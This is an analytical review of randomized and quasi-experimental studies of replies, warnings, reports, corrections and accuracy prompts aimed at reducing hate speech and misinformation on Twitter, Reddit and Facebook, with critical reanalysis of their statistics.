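- Traditional perspective-taking asked the sender to consider how hurtful the tweet would be if he belonged to the group he had attacked.
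- Analogical perspective-taking asked him to remember the last time someone attacked him on Twitter, and told him that members of the group must feel the same way reading his comment.
- Perspective-getting reported that a friend or colleague from the group had received tweets like this and that "they hurt every time."

The disapproval message told the recipient that the sender understood his anger but that he shouldn't use such language. The table gives each message's effect relative to no reply, in standard deviations, with the adjusted p-value in parentheses.

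| Message | Users | Deleted the tweet | Xenophobic share of later tweets | Likes on the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional perspective-taking | 337 | +0.125 (0.252) | −0.053 (0.760) | −0.114 (0.192) |
| Analogical perspective-taking | 357 | +0.172 (0.052) | −0.113 (0.128) | −0.150 (0.040) |
| Perspective-getting | 399 | +0.124 (0.200) | −0.084 (0.400) | −0.132 (0.073) |
| Disapproval | 377 | +0.061 (0.626) | −0.105 (0.372) | −0.059 (0.467) |

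Asking people to remember being attacked had the largest estimated effect on all three outcomes, though only the effect on likes stayed significant after adjustment. The researchers had expected perspective-getting to work best, as it had in door-to-door canvassing. They suggest that a tweet is too short for a story to draw readers in, while readers already have their own memories of being attacked. This explanation is plausible, but the differences among the three versions are small enough to be due to chance.

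The comparison with disapproval is just as uncertain. Users who received a disapproving message deleted their tweets 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% in the control group and 8.7% in the empathy groups combined. Even the analogical message did not lead to clearly more deletions than disapproval (p = 0.10). Disapproval had a larger estimated effect than two of the three empathetic messages on the share of later tweets that were xenophobic, the outcome that matters most for future victims. These results do not establish that empathy changes habits in a way that a polite reprimand does not.

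The most novel result is that tweets that drew an empathetic reply received fewer likes, averaging 0.91 over the four weeks against 1.98 in the control group. The researchers recorded deleted tweets as having zero likes, but this explains little of the gap. The extra deletions, 3.6% of tweets, would lower an average of about two by less than 0.1, unless people mainly deleted their most popular tweets. Bystanders therefore seem to have been less willing to like tweets that had drawn an empathetic reply. A few popular tweets could still distort an average this low, although the results were similar when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values.

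Both trials support the claim that an empathetic reply gets more people to delete the tweet it answers. The absolute effect was much smaller in the second trial, with one extra deletion per 28 replies instead of one per 12. Both trials excluded accounts that disappeared or that Twitter suspended. The second lost 339 of its 2,441 senders this way, probably including some of the most abusive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, later used empathy messages again on X, alongside replies written by a language model.

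### Calming the conversation

Other replies don't mention the victim. They treat an insult as a quarrel that has got out of hand and ask people to keep it friendly. Some observational evidence suggests that tone matters, at least within a single discussion. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people posting hate speech for the first time in 104 hateful Reddit forums. They matched newcomers who received counterspeech with similar ones who received another kind of reply or none. Those who received counterspeech were less likely to keep posting in the forum, and whether it was rude made no detectable difference. But rude counterspeech made further hostility in the same discussion more likely. Despite the matching, newcomers who received counterspeech may have differed from the others from the start,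 and people who leave one forum may post the same things in another.

In *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues used a fully automated bot to try to calm people. For about six months, it monitored the Reddit forums r/MensRights, where most users are men, and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When it detected a personal attack, it waited three to six minutes before replying so that it would not look automated. For the bot, the researchers had bought an account with a posting history and given it a man's name. To make the account seem human, one of them also posted from it daily on topics such as jazz albums and the habits of octopuses.

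Software assembled each reply from interchangeable phrases, starting with a friendly opening. One set of replies then voiced disapproval, as in "let's try to express our points without hurtful language." A second set praised respect and open-mindedness in general terms, and a third reminded the attacker that there were "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen." The disapproving replies also told attackers that the writer understood how they felt, which is the second kind of empathy that Schirch and colleagues describe. The bot's detector was more than 93% precise on 477,851 comments from the same two forums, a much more realistic test than one in which half the comments are insults.

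The researchers measured personal attacks as a share of each user's comments over the 60 days before and after the reply.

| Reply | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General standards | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three groups improved significantly compared with users who received no reply, and the effects of the three kinds of message did not differ significantly (p = 0.68). For someone who writes 300 comments in two months, the change in the empathy group would mean six attacks instead of seven or eight.

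This was a quasi-experiment, however, and its comparison group was weak. The 437 untreated users came from other forums. The bot reached its targets just after an attack, whereas the researchers picked a random moment for the comparison users, who needed only to have attacked someone in the previous 60 days. Every treated group also started with a higher rate of attacks than the untreated users. Regression to the mean would therefore produce a fall in attacks among treated users and little change among the others, much as the table shows. The empathy group ended with the same attack rate as the untreated users.

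Another problem is that one of the selection rules appears to require users to have posted at least as many comments after the intervention as before it. If so, the study excluded anyone whom the reply drove away or silenced. Bilewicz and colleagues report that a comparison of r/MensRights as a whole with similar forums also favored the bot, which is somewhat reassuring. They acknowledge that the study was not randomized and call for a trial that is. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company that developed the detection software.

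### Seven replies to an insult

Hemphill and colleagues ran a randomized trial on Reddit at about the same time but published it only in 2026. Between November 2019 and April 2020, their system identified 26,298 users who had insulted someone, and they assigned 2,955 to receive a reply. After a pilot, they kept the bots out of forums on men's rights, gaming, sports and mental health, where replies seemed likely to be unwelcome. They then followed users for one week.

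The abstract mentions five strategies, but the trial used seven:

- Apologize: say sorry that the conversation "got so dark" and ask for more civility.
- Appreciate: thank people for debating, or praise the forum, while asking for civility.
- Avoid: express dismay and urge others to leave the thread.
- Compromise: suggest agreeing to disagree.
- Confront: "Just stop with the insults already."
- Meme: post a humorous image about respect or staying calm.
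- Smooth: "Hey man, do you need a hug?"

None of these asks the user to imagine being the person he insulted. Where they express empathy, it is for the people arguing.

The paper's results do not show that automated replies generally reduce the rate of insults, although its abstract concludes that they can. Replies made almost no difference to whether a user insulted anyone again in the following week (odds ratio 1.013, where 1 means no difference). This is the trial's most trustworthy comparison because it compares the full treated and control groups. Users who received a reply posted an average of 1.22 insults that week, compared with 1.14 in the control group. All seven strategies had a higher average than the control group.

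The evidence of benefit comes from a second model, which covers only the 9,229 users who did insult someone again and predicts how many insults they posted. It estimates a ratio of 1.064 for receiving a reply and multiplies this by 0.987 for every percentage point of the user's comments in the previous month that were insults. If x is that percentage, a reply changes the predicted number of insults by a factor of

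1.064 × 0.987^x

For a user with no earlier insults, the model predicts that a reply increases insults by 6.4%. The predicted increase shrinks as the user's earlier insult rate rises, and reaches zero at about 4.7% (ln(1.064)/−ln(0.987)). Above that rate, the model predicts that a reply reduces insults. It predicts a rise of about 4% for a user with an earlier rate of 2%, and a fall of about 7% for a user with a rate of 10%. These figures assume that the researchers entered earlier insults as a plain percentage. If they first subtracted the average, the threshold is 4.7 percentage points above the average user's rate.

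A rate of 4.7% is high. Among the users Bilewicz and colleagues studied, all of whom had attacked someone, about 2% of comments were attacks. The comparison is rough because the detectors and forums differ, but it suggests that many people who insult others online fall below 4.7%, in the unfavorable range.

Even the benefit for frequent insulters is doubtful. A third model, which covers all 23,756 users with results, predicts the percentage of next week's comments that were insults. For a user whose comments were 10% insults the month before, it predicts 2.9% without a reply and 3.2% with one. This model and the count model could both be right if, as the researchers suggest is possible, replies led frequent insulters to comment less. But they also report no difference in total comments between the treated and control groups. The count model also includes only people who insulted again, and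 a reply might change who those people are, so randomization no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

The paper's discussion section recommends appreciation as the most effective strategy and warns moderators against apologies and compromise. The next table shows the count model's predictions for each strategy next to the paper's description of the results. It covers users with insults in 2% of their earlier comments and users with insults in 10%. As before, the predictions apply only to people who insulted someone during the following week.

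| Strategy | Users | Average insults | Predicted change at 2% | Predicted change at 10% | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 258 | 1.20 | −1% | 0% | No significant difference |
| Appreciate | 269 | 1.24 | +19% | −22% | Fewer insults |
| Avoid | 447 | 1.24 | −3% | −6% | No significant difference |
| Compromise | 474 | 1.18 | −11% | −8% | No significant difference |
| Confront | 509 | 1.28 | +2% | −22% | Fewer insults |
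| Meme | 479 | 1.17 | +3% | +21% | More insults |
| Smooth | 272 | 1.25 | +33% | +33% | No significant difference |

The descriptions of Smooth and Compromise contradict the paper's own numbers. Smooth has a ratio of 1.325 and Compromise has a ratio of 0.879, both marked as significant at the 1% level. By this measure, Compromise, which moderators should supposedly avoid, is associated with fewer insults among both light and frequent insulters. The case against Compromise rests on other results, in which it raised both the odds of insulting again and the later percentage of insults among all but the lightest offenders.

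The results for appreciation conflict in the opposite direction. Users who received it seemed somewhat more likely to insult again, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (p < 0.1), and the favorable estimate for the number of insults applies only to users whose earlier rate of insults was above about 5%. With seven strategies, three outcomes and a separate interaction for each, some contradictory results are to be expected. The researchers say they did not set out to test hypotheses about individual strategies, which makes the firm advice to moderators hard to justify.

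Memes gained more karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes and downvotes, than any other type of reply, yet frequent insulters who received a meme posted more insults afterwards. Hemphill and colleagues describe the community's response as positive, but their model compares the strategies with one another, not with ordinary comments.

The paper also concludes that the bots caused no backlash, because users were less insulting in the week after a reply than their earlier behavior would predict. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if the replies did nothing. The paper adds that the trial had no true control group, because ignoring an insult implicitly condones it. But without the bots, the insults would have been met with silence, so the users who received no reply are the right comparison for detecting backfire. Compared with them, people with few earlier insults showed a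 significant increase in the count model, which would count as backfire if it held up in an analysis that included every user. The trial's main comparison shows neither a general backlash nor a general benefit.

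## Warnings of suspension and other consequences

Someone who thinks he may lose his account over his next slur has a self-interested reason to hold back, whatever he feels about the people he insults and whatever his friends think. Criminologists call this deterrence. In the simplest model, a person compares what he gains from an offense with the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A warning should change what he does only if it raises his estimate of the probability or severity of punishment, so its effect in the long run depends on the platform actually punishing people.

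Twitter seldom suspended users who posted hateful tweets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted them. Hateful tweets disappeared hardly more often than other tweets, and violent ones disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets.

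Users seem to think the risk is much higher. Jiménez-Durán (2021, *The Economics of Content Moderation*) asked about 3,000 American Twitter users how likely the company was to act on a hateful tweet. The median guess was 36%. His own figure was 3.6% or 9.1%, depending on how many readers had to agree that a tweet was hateful. Deterrence on Twitter may therefore have depended partly on users overestimating the risk, and a warning that gave the true odds could have made some people less careful. But the respondents were ordinary users, and people who post slurs every week without penalty probably judge the risk more accurately.

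### Followers of suspended accounts

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues looked for people to whom the threat of suspension would seem real. They chose users of hateful language who followed someone Twitter had just suspended. Such users often don't know about the suspension until somebody tells them.

A suspended account's list of followers disappears with it, so the researchers had to save the lists before any suspensions. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 recent tweets that contained a word from Munger's list of offensive terms. Of the 38,444 people who had written them, the researchers kept the 5,754 who had joined Twitter that year, since they expected Twitter to suspend new accounts more readily. They saved these users' lists of followers, and within 14 days Twitter had suspended 59 of the accounts. After dropping accounts with too few suitable followers, the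 researchers had 27 suspended accounts and 4,327 followers who had used the listed words in at least 3% of their tweets. One suspended account supplied 1,889 of these followers, or 44%, so the results depend heavily on that account's followers.

The researchers randomly assigned each follower to one of six warnings or to no message. The warnings came from six accounts with about 100 followers each. All of them named the suspended account and said that the sender suspected hateful language was the reason. They then varied three things that deterrence theory treats as important:

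- Cost: the milder version said that the user might "get suspended temporarily", and the harsher one that he might lose his posts, friends and followers for good.
- Legitimacy, meaning whether the warning seems fair: the stronger version acknowledged the user's right to express himself before mentioning suspension.
- Credibility, meaning whether the user believes the threat will come true, which depends partly on the sender's apparent authority.

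Over the following week, the share of tweets containing a listed word was 0.7 percentage points lower among warned users than in the control group. The average before the trial was about 7%, so this was a 10% reduction, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The average participant tweeted eight times a day, which would mean about 0.4 fewer such tweets per warned user that week, or one fewer for every two or three warnings.

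Yildirim and colleagues found no effect over the month after the warning, and press coverage reported that the effect had worn off by then. But the monthly figure averages all four weeks, so an effect confined to the first week would appear as a reduction of about 2.5%, far too small for this trial to detect. The trial would probably also have missed an effect that faded slowly and averaged 5% over the month. It therefore supports an effect in the first week but provides little evidence of how quickly that effect ended.

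More than 200 people responded to the warnings, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. Some were angry, and others wanted to know which tweets had prompted the message. But no version of the warning raised the average share of hateful tweets over either period.

### Fear, or being noticed

The polite warning attracted the most attention. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), reported a 15% to 20% reduction after it. The evidence that politeness helped is weak. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the stronger message in each pair would work better, but none of the three comparisons supported it. With around 600 users per message, and before any adjustment for earlier posting, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference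 of about 0.16 SD, which is nearly twice the effect of receiving any warning.

The two warnings about how much a user would lose if suspended had the smallest estimated effects, and neither differed clearly from sending nothing. This counts somewhat against deterrence as the explanation, because someone afraid of losing his account should respond to hearing how much he would lose. Engadget's *Personalized warnings could reduce hate speech on Twitter, researchers say* quotes Yildirim suggesting that learning somebody was watching made the difference. His coauthor Joshua Tucker told Popular Science that the news of the suspension may have been enough of a wake-up call. In their article, the researchers add that a warning may simply make people reflect on their language, much as accuracy prompts make them reflect on whether news is true.

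Telling these explanations apart would require another group that heard from a similar stranger who made no threat. Other trials of warnings don't show which explanation is right. Hangartner and colleagues sent a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet, which also told people they had an audience, but it had no consistent effect. A generic warning of consequences did reduce hate in a trial published in 2024.

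### Harassment of activists under an authoritarian government

*Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) analyzes a trial in which threatening to report harassers did not deter them. An NGO ran the trial on Twitter in a country where courts have jailed people for up to four years over posts against the government. The researchers name neither the country nor the NGO, for fear of reprisals. The harassers attacked the values and loyalty of opposition figures. Most had few followers (the median was ten), and government agents may have run many of the accounts. The researchers doubted that appeals to empathy or a shared identity could work on such people, so the remaining option was to threaten to report them.

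The NGO began with a list of 12 well-known victims and four well-known harassers. Software scored the toxicity of each harasser's replies to other users. Staff then read the replies that scored above 0.9 and picked out those that broke Twitter's rules on hateful conduct or abuse. The NGO added anyone who had received such a reply to its list of victims and searched the replies to that person for more harassers.

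Most of the resulting network was star-shaped, with many harassers attacking one prominent victim or one harasser attacking many victims. A message about one pair could therefore affect others through the central account. To limit this, the researchers cut 115 links between stars and left the central accounts out of the analysis, but kept both members of isolated pairs. This left 391 harassers and 1,020 victims.

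For each treated pair, the NGO reported the harasser's latest abusive post to Twitter. It then either replied publicly to the post or sent the victim a direct message. Both messages said that the post was harassment, that the sender had reported it and that the victim was "not alone". Control pairs received nothing.

Over about six weeks in spring 2023, neither the number nor the toxicity of the posts that harassers sent their victims changed significantly. Twitter told the NGO that the reported posts weren't harassment, and every harasser's account stayed active. But the comparison included only 384 harassers, so it could have missed a small deterrent effect. Without adjustment for earlier behavior, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.29 SD, three times the effect that Yildirim and colleagues found.

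The effects on victims depended on who could see the message.

| Outcome for victims | Public reply | Private message |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (posts, replies, accounts followed) | −0.06 SD (p = 0.12) | +0.09 SD (p = 0.11, one-sided) |
| Followers' engagement with their posts | −0.06 SD (p = 0.03) | +0.05 SD (p = 0.16, one-sided) |

The researchers had predicted increases, so they tested the private message's effects with one-sided tests, which count only an increase as evidence of an effect. Two-sided tests would roughly double those p-values. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that private support encourages victims. The evidence for a difference between the private and public versions is stronger, with p-values of about 0.05 for activity and 0.06 for engagement.

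The fall in engagement after public replies meets the definition of backfire, and it harmed the people the NGO was trying to help. Likes on the victims' posts fell by 25% and replies by 26%. Ferrali and Larreguy attribute this to fear, saying that followers saw the public reply and worried that they would be next. They point out that victims posted less only in the first weeks, while engagement stayed low throughout. But views of the victims' posts also fell, by 40%. Twitter's ranking system may have shown the posts to fewer people, which would have reduced likes and replies even if nobody was afraid.

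### Reports the author never hears about

The NGO messaged users and reported them to Twitter at the same time, whereas Jiménez-Durán's experiment used reports alone. In July and August 2020 he collected 6,148 tweets. Nearly all used a slur about disability in phrases such as "You are a ...", and a few used a term that denies the Holocaust. He reported a random half of the tweets for hateful conduct the day after collecting them. As far as he knew, Twitter did not tell users that someone had reported them, so any change in their behavior would have to come from how Twitter responded to the reports.

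Twitter removed 3.5% of the reported tweets within three weeks, compared with 2.1% of the others. This is a 66% relative increase, but only one additional removal for every 71 reports. Reporting had no significant effect on suspensions, on the reported users' later activity (up 7.5%) or on the share of their later tweets that were toxic (down about 2%).

Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderating content doesn't necessarily moderate users, but his trial could hardly have shown otherwise. If losing a tweet led authors to halve their share of toxic tweets, the 1.4 extra removals per 100 reports would lower the average share across all reported authors by 0.7%. Twitter also seems to have imposed penalties that outsiders can't see, such as temporary locks, on about 6% of reported authors. Even if the reports caused all of these penalties and each had the same effect as a removal, the average would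 fall by only about 4%.

The people attacked in the tweets spent an estimated 13 more minutes per week posting and liking, an increase of 13.4% (p = 0.008). This is encouraging but puzzling, because so few reports led to anything. Over three weeks, the increase was 0.65 hours per person, on an average of five hours. If it came entirely from the 8% or so of cases in which Twitter may have acted on the report, each of those people must have added about eight hours. Jiménez-Durán suggests that some victims had reported the tweets themselves and heard back from Twitter. That could explain part of the increase, but chance may well have contributed.

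### Strangers and platforms

A stranger's warning depends on the platform's power to punish. Yildirim and colleagues could point to an actual suspension, while the NGO could point only to a report that Twitter then rejected. Deterrence theory predicts that warnings citing an actual suspension would work better, and they did. But the two groups of targets also differed in other ways, and a government agent who harasses activists as part of his job may not care about losing an account with ten followers.

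Yildirim and colleagues expected a warning from Twitter itself to have more effect, since the company knows whom it has suspended and can carry out the threat. They still advised Twitter to run tests first, because users might react with more anger to a powerful company than to a concerned stranger. Twitter also suspends some people by mistake, and a warning that named them would tell their followers they had been punished for hate speech. The researchers suggested leaving the name out, though that might weaken the message. In 2020 Twitter tested prompts to reconsider a reply before posting it, but those tests don't show how users would react to a warning about suspension.

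The same warning would be less accurate today. X suspended about 2,300 accounts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024, according to Social Media Today, compared with the 111,000 that Twitter reported in 2022. Users filed 56.6 million reports of hateful conduct in those six months of 2024, according to X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. Suspensions for all reasons have increased. ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* gives a total of 5.3 million in the first half of 2024, more than three times as many as in the same months of 2022. X mostly responds to hate speech by acting on the post rather than the account. It removed or labeled about 5 million posts as hateful in the first half of 2024, so a warning that a post may be removed would now be more accurate than a warning of suspension.

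Stricter enforcement would make warnings more credible, and Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms can afford it. The detectors they tested made too many mistakes to be used for automatic punishment, but half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the detectors scored highest. In a simulation, human reviewers who checked the highest-scoring tweets first prevented 80% of engagement with English-language hate, at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

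### Holding back without changing one's mind

A threat may teach people to hide their hatred without reducing it. Yildirim and colleagues aimed only for what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, which means fewer or milder offenses. Their measure, the share of tweets that contain certain words, fits that aim. But like Munger's slur count, it can't distinguish users who reconsidered their views from users who hid them for a week. It also can't show whether warned users became wary of legitimate political argument. The fading of the effect doesn't show that users were only hiding their views, because the effect of Munger's reply also faded, and his reply contained no threat.

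Suppressing hate online may reduce harm offline even when it doesn't change people's attitudes. Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller studied the Network Enforcement Act, a German law that fined social media companies for failing to remove hateful posts. After it took effect, posts became less hateful, and hate crimes against refugees fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. Attitudes toward refugees did not change. The researchers attribute the fall in hate crimes partly to perpetrators finding it harder to coordinate. The law threatened companies, not individual users, so the study is not evidence that warnings prevent violence.

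## Public corrections and private reminders about accuracy

In two Twitter experiments by overlapping teams, public corrections slightly lowered the quality of the news that people shared over the next day, while a private question about an unrelated headline slightly raised it. These results make it less certain that telling people a story is false helps, though there are reasons to expect it to. Unlike people who post slurs, who usually know what they are doing, many people who share false news don't realize that it is false, and most Americans say they want to share only accurate news.

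### Corrections from a stranger

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied 2,000 Twitter users who had posted a link to one of 11 false political articles. The fact-checking site Snopes had debunked all 11 articles, including one that said Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country had. About three-quarters of the users leaned conservative.

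The corrections came from 12 bots that the team had set up roughly three months earlier. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, describes how the team made the accounts look real. All the bots posed as American men, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers bought each bot 1,000 followers and had it retweet politicians and news outlets from its own side. The bots then replied publicly to the false posts, saying that they were uncertain about the article, that it might not be true and that Snopes had rated it false, with a link. The day before replying, the bots had followed a random half of the users and liked three of each user's tweets.

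The replies were polite and came from strangers. They arrived an average of about 81 days after the original tweet, according to 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, a page of reading notes on the paper.

The researchers randomly assigned each user a day to receive a correction in the two weeks from January 30, 2020, and sent about 114 corrections a day. Each day, they compared what newly corrected users shared over the next 24 hours with what users still waiting for a correction shared. This stepped-wedge design replaces a permanent control group. It makes good use of a small sample because almost everyone contributes to both sides of the comparison. However, the number of uncorrected users shrinks every day, which makes lasting effects hard to measure.

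Twitter suspended the bots after they had sent 1,586 corrections, so 414 users never received one. About 130 of those corrections failed to arrive. According to 1cademy, the analysis kept the 414 users as controls and counted the users whose corrections had failed as treated, so the result is an intention-to-treat effect.

In the 24 hours after a correction, the quality of the news sources that users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became just over 1% more partisan and the language about 3% more toxic, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* These small changes count as backfire. Users' own posts did not change. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since these posts contained 9,289 links to rated news sites, compared with 7,215 in the retweets.

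### A question about an unrelated headline

*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a Twitter experiment that used private messages and did not correct anyone. The researchers looked for users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that professional fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Twitter allowed direct messages only to an account's own followers, so the researchers created bots with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and used them to follow 136,379 of these users. About 8% followed back. After excluding some of them, including likely bots and people who shared too few links to rated news sites, the researchers had 5,379 users.

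Each user received a private message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a single nonpolitical headline was. Pennycook and colleagues expected few answers, but thought that reading the question would be enough to make users think about accuracy. They assigned each user a random date for the message and, as in the correction experiment, compared users who had just received it with users who had not yet received it.

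The researchers measured quality with fact-checkers' trust ratings of 60 news sites, on a scale from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and *The New York Times* 0.93. Before the message, the links that users shared had an average score of 0.34. The message raised that average by 0.007 (p = 0.009), or 2.1%, over the next 24 hours. That figure includes the many days on which a user would have shared no rated news, when the message could make no difference. Without those days, they estimate an increase of 4.8%, or about 0.016. Replacing a Breitbart link with one to *The New York Times* in every 47 rated links shared would have the same effect.

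The paper also reports that "sharing discernment", the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to fake or hyperpartisan ones, was 2.8 times higher after the message. The increase was small in absolute terms, at 0.059 links per user per day, or one link a day for every 17 users. The ratio is large because discernment started close to zero, as 46.6% of the links these users shared had gone to misleading sites.

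Technical problems affected this experiment too. Twitter blocked the bots partway through one day of messages, disabled automatic messaging on another and revoked the accounts' credentials on a third. The main analysis excludes the day Twitter revoked the credentials, when only 184 of 369 planned messages went out.

The analysis was also not fully settled in advance. The researchers did not preregister the first of three waves of data collection, and they preregistered different analyses for the other two. They later realized that none of these plans gave a valid estimate, because the plans ignored days without any news links and the message itself might affect whether someone shared news. They therefore ran 192 analyses that made different reasonable choices, and 82% showed a significant improvement. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on one choice, but all 192 analyses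 use the same tweets, so they cannot replace a second experiment.

The experiment also had no group that received a friendly message about something other than accuracy. People who follow back a cooking bot may be unusual, although the researchers found that they were more conservative than those who did not and more likely to have since lost their accounts, which suggests that they were harder to persuade. It is unknown how long the effect lasts. Pennycook and Rand (2022) say in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* that the experiment had too little statistical power to look beyond 24 hours.

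### What people have in mind when they share

Pennycook and colleagues explain their result with a limited-attention model. It starts from the usual economic assumption that people do what gives them the most value, or utility, and adds that they weigh only the considerations they happen to have in mind. With just two considerations, accuracy and politics, the utility of sharing a story is

U = −(a₁ × β₁ × F) + (a₂ × β₂ × P)

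F is 1 if the person would judge the story false on reflection, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the story suits his politics. His preferences are β₁, how much he dislikes sharing falsehoods, and β₂, how much he likes sharing news that favors his side. The two a terms describe his attention, and each is 1 if he is thinking about the corresponding consideration at the moment and 0 otherwise. The higher U is, the more likely he is to share. The full model allows for more considerations, such as humor, and assumes that a person can attend to only some of them at once.

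Suppose a user cares more about accuracy (β₁ = 3) than about politics (β₂ = 2). If he has both in mind when he sees a false story that favors his party, the utility of sharing it, U, is −3 + 2 = −1, and he scrolls past. If he is thinking only about politics, U is +2, and he shares it. For a true story that favors his party, U is +2 in both cases. An accuracy prompt makes him more likely to think about accuracy (a₁ = 1), so it should reduce his sharing of false stories without affecting his sharing of true ones or changing what he values.

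Under the model, a prompt will fail if someone believes the false story, because F is then 0 however carefully they think about it. It will also fail if they care more about politics than about truth, because they will share the story knowing it is false.

Surveys give some idea of how common each case is. In one, 51% of Republicans would have considered sharing a headline about the arrest of 500 migrants with suicide vests, though only 16% thought it accurate. In another, some participants had to rate the accuracy of every headline before deciding whether to share it, which removes inattention. They were willing to share about half as many false headlines as the control group, and they believed about two-thirds of the ones they would still share. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that inattention accounted for 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief for 33% and deliberate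 sharing of falsehoods for 16%.

These percentages depend on the headlines, most of which were blatantly false. If the false stories in circulation are more plausible, more of the sharing will come from people who believe them, and prompts will have less effect. The percentages also come from survey respondents, who may be more eager to appear careful than people scrolling on their phones.

### Does embarrassment explain the harm?

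David Rand, who worked on both experiments, told MIT News that a public correction seems to shift people's attention away from accuracy, perhaps to social concerns such as embarrassment. In the model, such concerns compete with accuracy for attention. This would also explain why only retweets got worse. People spend time on the posts they write but retweet in a moment, so whatever is already on their minds has more influence on retweets. Consistent with this, the private question improved retweets without comment and had no detectable effect on posts that users wrote or added a comment to.

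The harm was slightly greater when the bot claimed to belong to the user's own party, which seems to favor embarrassment over partisan anger as the explanation. However, delivery failures may account for part of this difference. When a bot from the opposing party had followed the user the day before, 18% of corrections failed to arrive, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups. Martel and colleagues think that many of these users had blocked the bot. Overall, about 11% of corrections from the opposing party failed, compared with 5% of those from the user's own party. The analysis counted failed corrections as delivered, so even if both kinds of bot had the same effect on the users they reached, the measured effects would have differed by about 6%.

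Irritation would explain the rise in toxicity, the largest of the three changes, at least as well as embarrassment would. An annoyed person might also retweet carelessly while taking ordinary care over their own posts. The experiment did not measure what users were thinking about. Mosleh and colleagues initially expected that a correction might make people pay more attention to accuracy, or might instead distract them or make them defensive. The model did not predict the outcome because it is consistent with either result, depending on which consideration the correction brings to mind.

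Other evidence makes the social explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) finds that people's willingness to share partisan news depends heavily on having a like-minded audience. If so, reminding people of their audience could make their retweets more partisan. Pennycook and Rand report that telling survey participants how much other people value accuracy did little to improve what they would share, perhaps because it made them think about other people as well as accuracy.

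Munger's replies to racist abuse relied on people's concern about what others think of them. Almost any audience that a man respects will think less of him for using a slur, so worrying about his standing makes him more likely to hold back. With political news, however, his followers may like him better for sharing a false story about the other side.

The two experiments can't show that publicity made the difference, because their messages differed in several other ways. The public correction came from a stranger and criticized something the user had done involving politics, while the private message came from an account the user had chosen to follow and concerned an unrelated headline, without criticizing anything. The users also came from different samples. A direct test would randomly assign similar people to a public correction, the same correction in private, or a public question about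 accuracy that accuses no one. Changing the tone alone seems less promising, since Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style of a correction has minimal effect.

### Accuracy advertisements

If people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy, a platform could reduce this by reminding millions of them to consider it, without checking any claims. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested this with advertisements on Facebook and Twitter. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran the Facebook trial, and academics ran the Twitter trial.

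The Facebook trial covered 33 million American users over three weeks in early 2023. In the treatment group, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements per user. The prompts included tips for thinking critically before sharing and a nine-second video that urged people to "check for accuracy". The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it. Their main outcome was whether a user shared any such post in the hour after the first prompt.

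The academics ran four experiments on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022. Three covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites or other questionable content. The fourth covered 81,290 less active users who had shared such links, but not recently. The campaigns lasted between 8 and 22 days and used 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. Users whom the advertisements reached saw about three a day.

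| Users | Change in misinformation shared | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, everyone (first hour) | −1.8% | −3.3% to −0.3% |
| Facebook, those who had shared misinformation in the previous week (first hour) | −2.6% | −4.4% to −0.8% |
| Twitter, recent sharers assigned to the campaign | −3.7% | −6.0% to −1.3% |
| Twitter, recent sharers who saw an advertisement | −6.3% | −10.1% to −2.3% |
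| Twitter, people who had not shared recently | +1.6% | −0.6% to +3.9% |

The Facebook rows show the chance of sharing any misinformation, while the Twitter rows show the number of posts. The advertisements reached only about 60% of the Twitter users assigned to see them, which is why the effect is larger among those who did see them.

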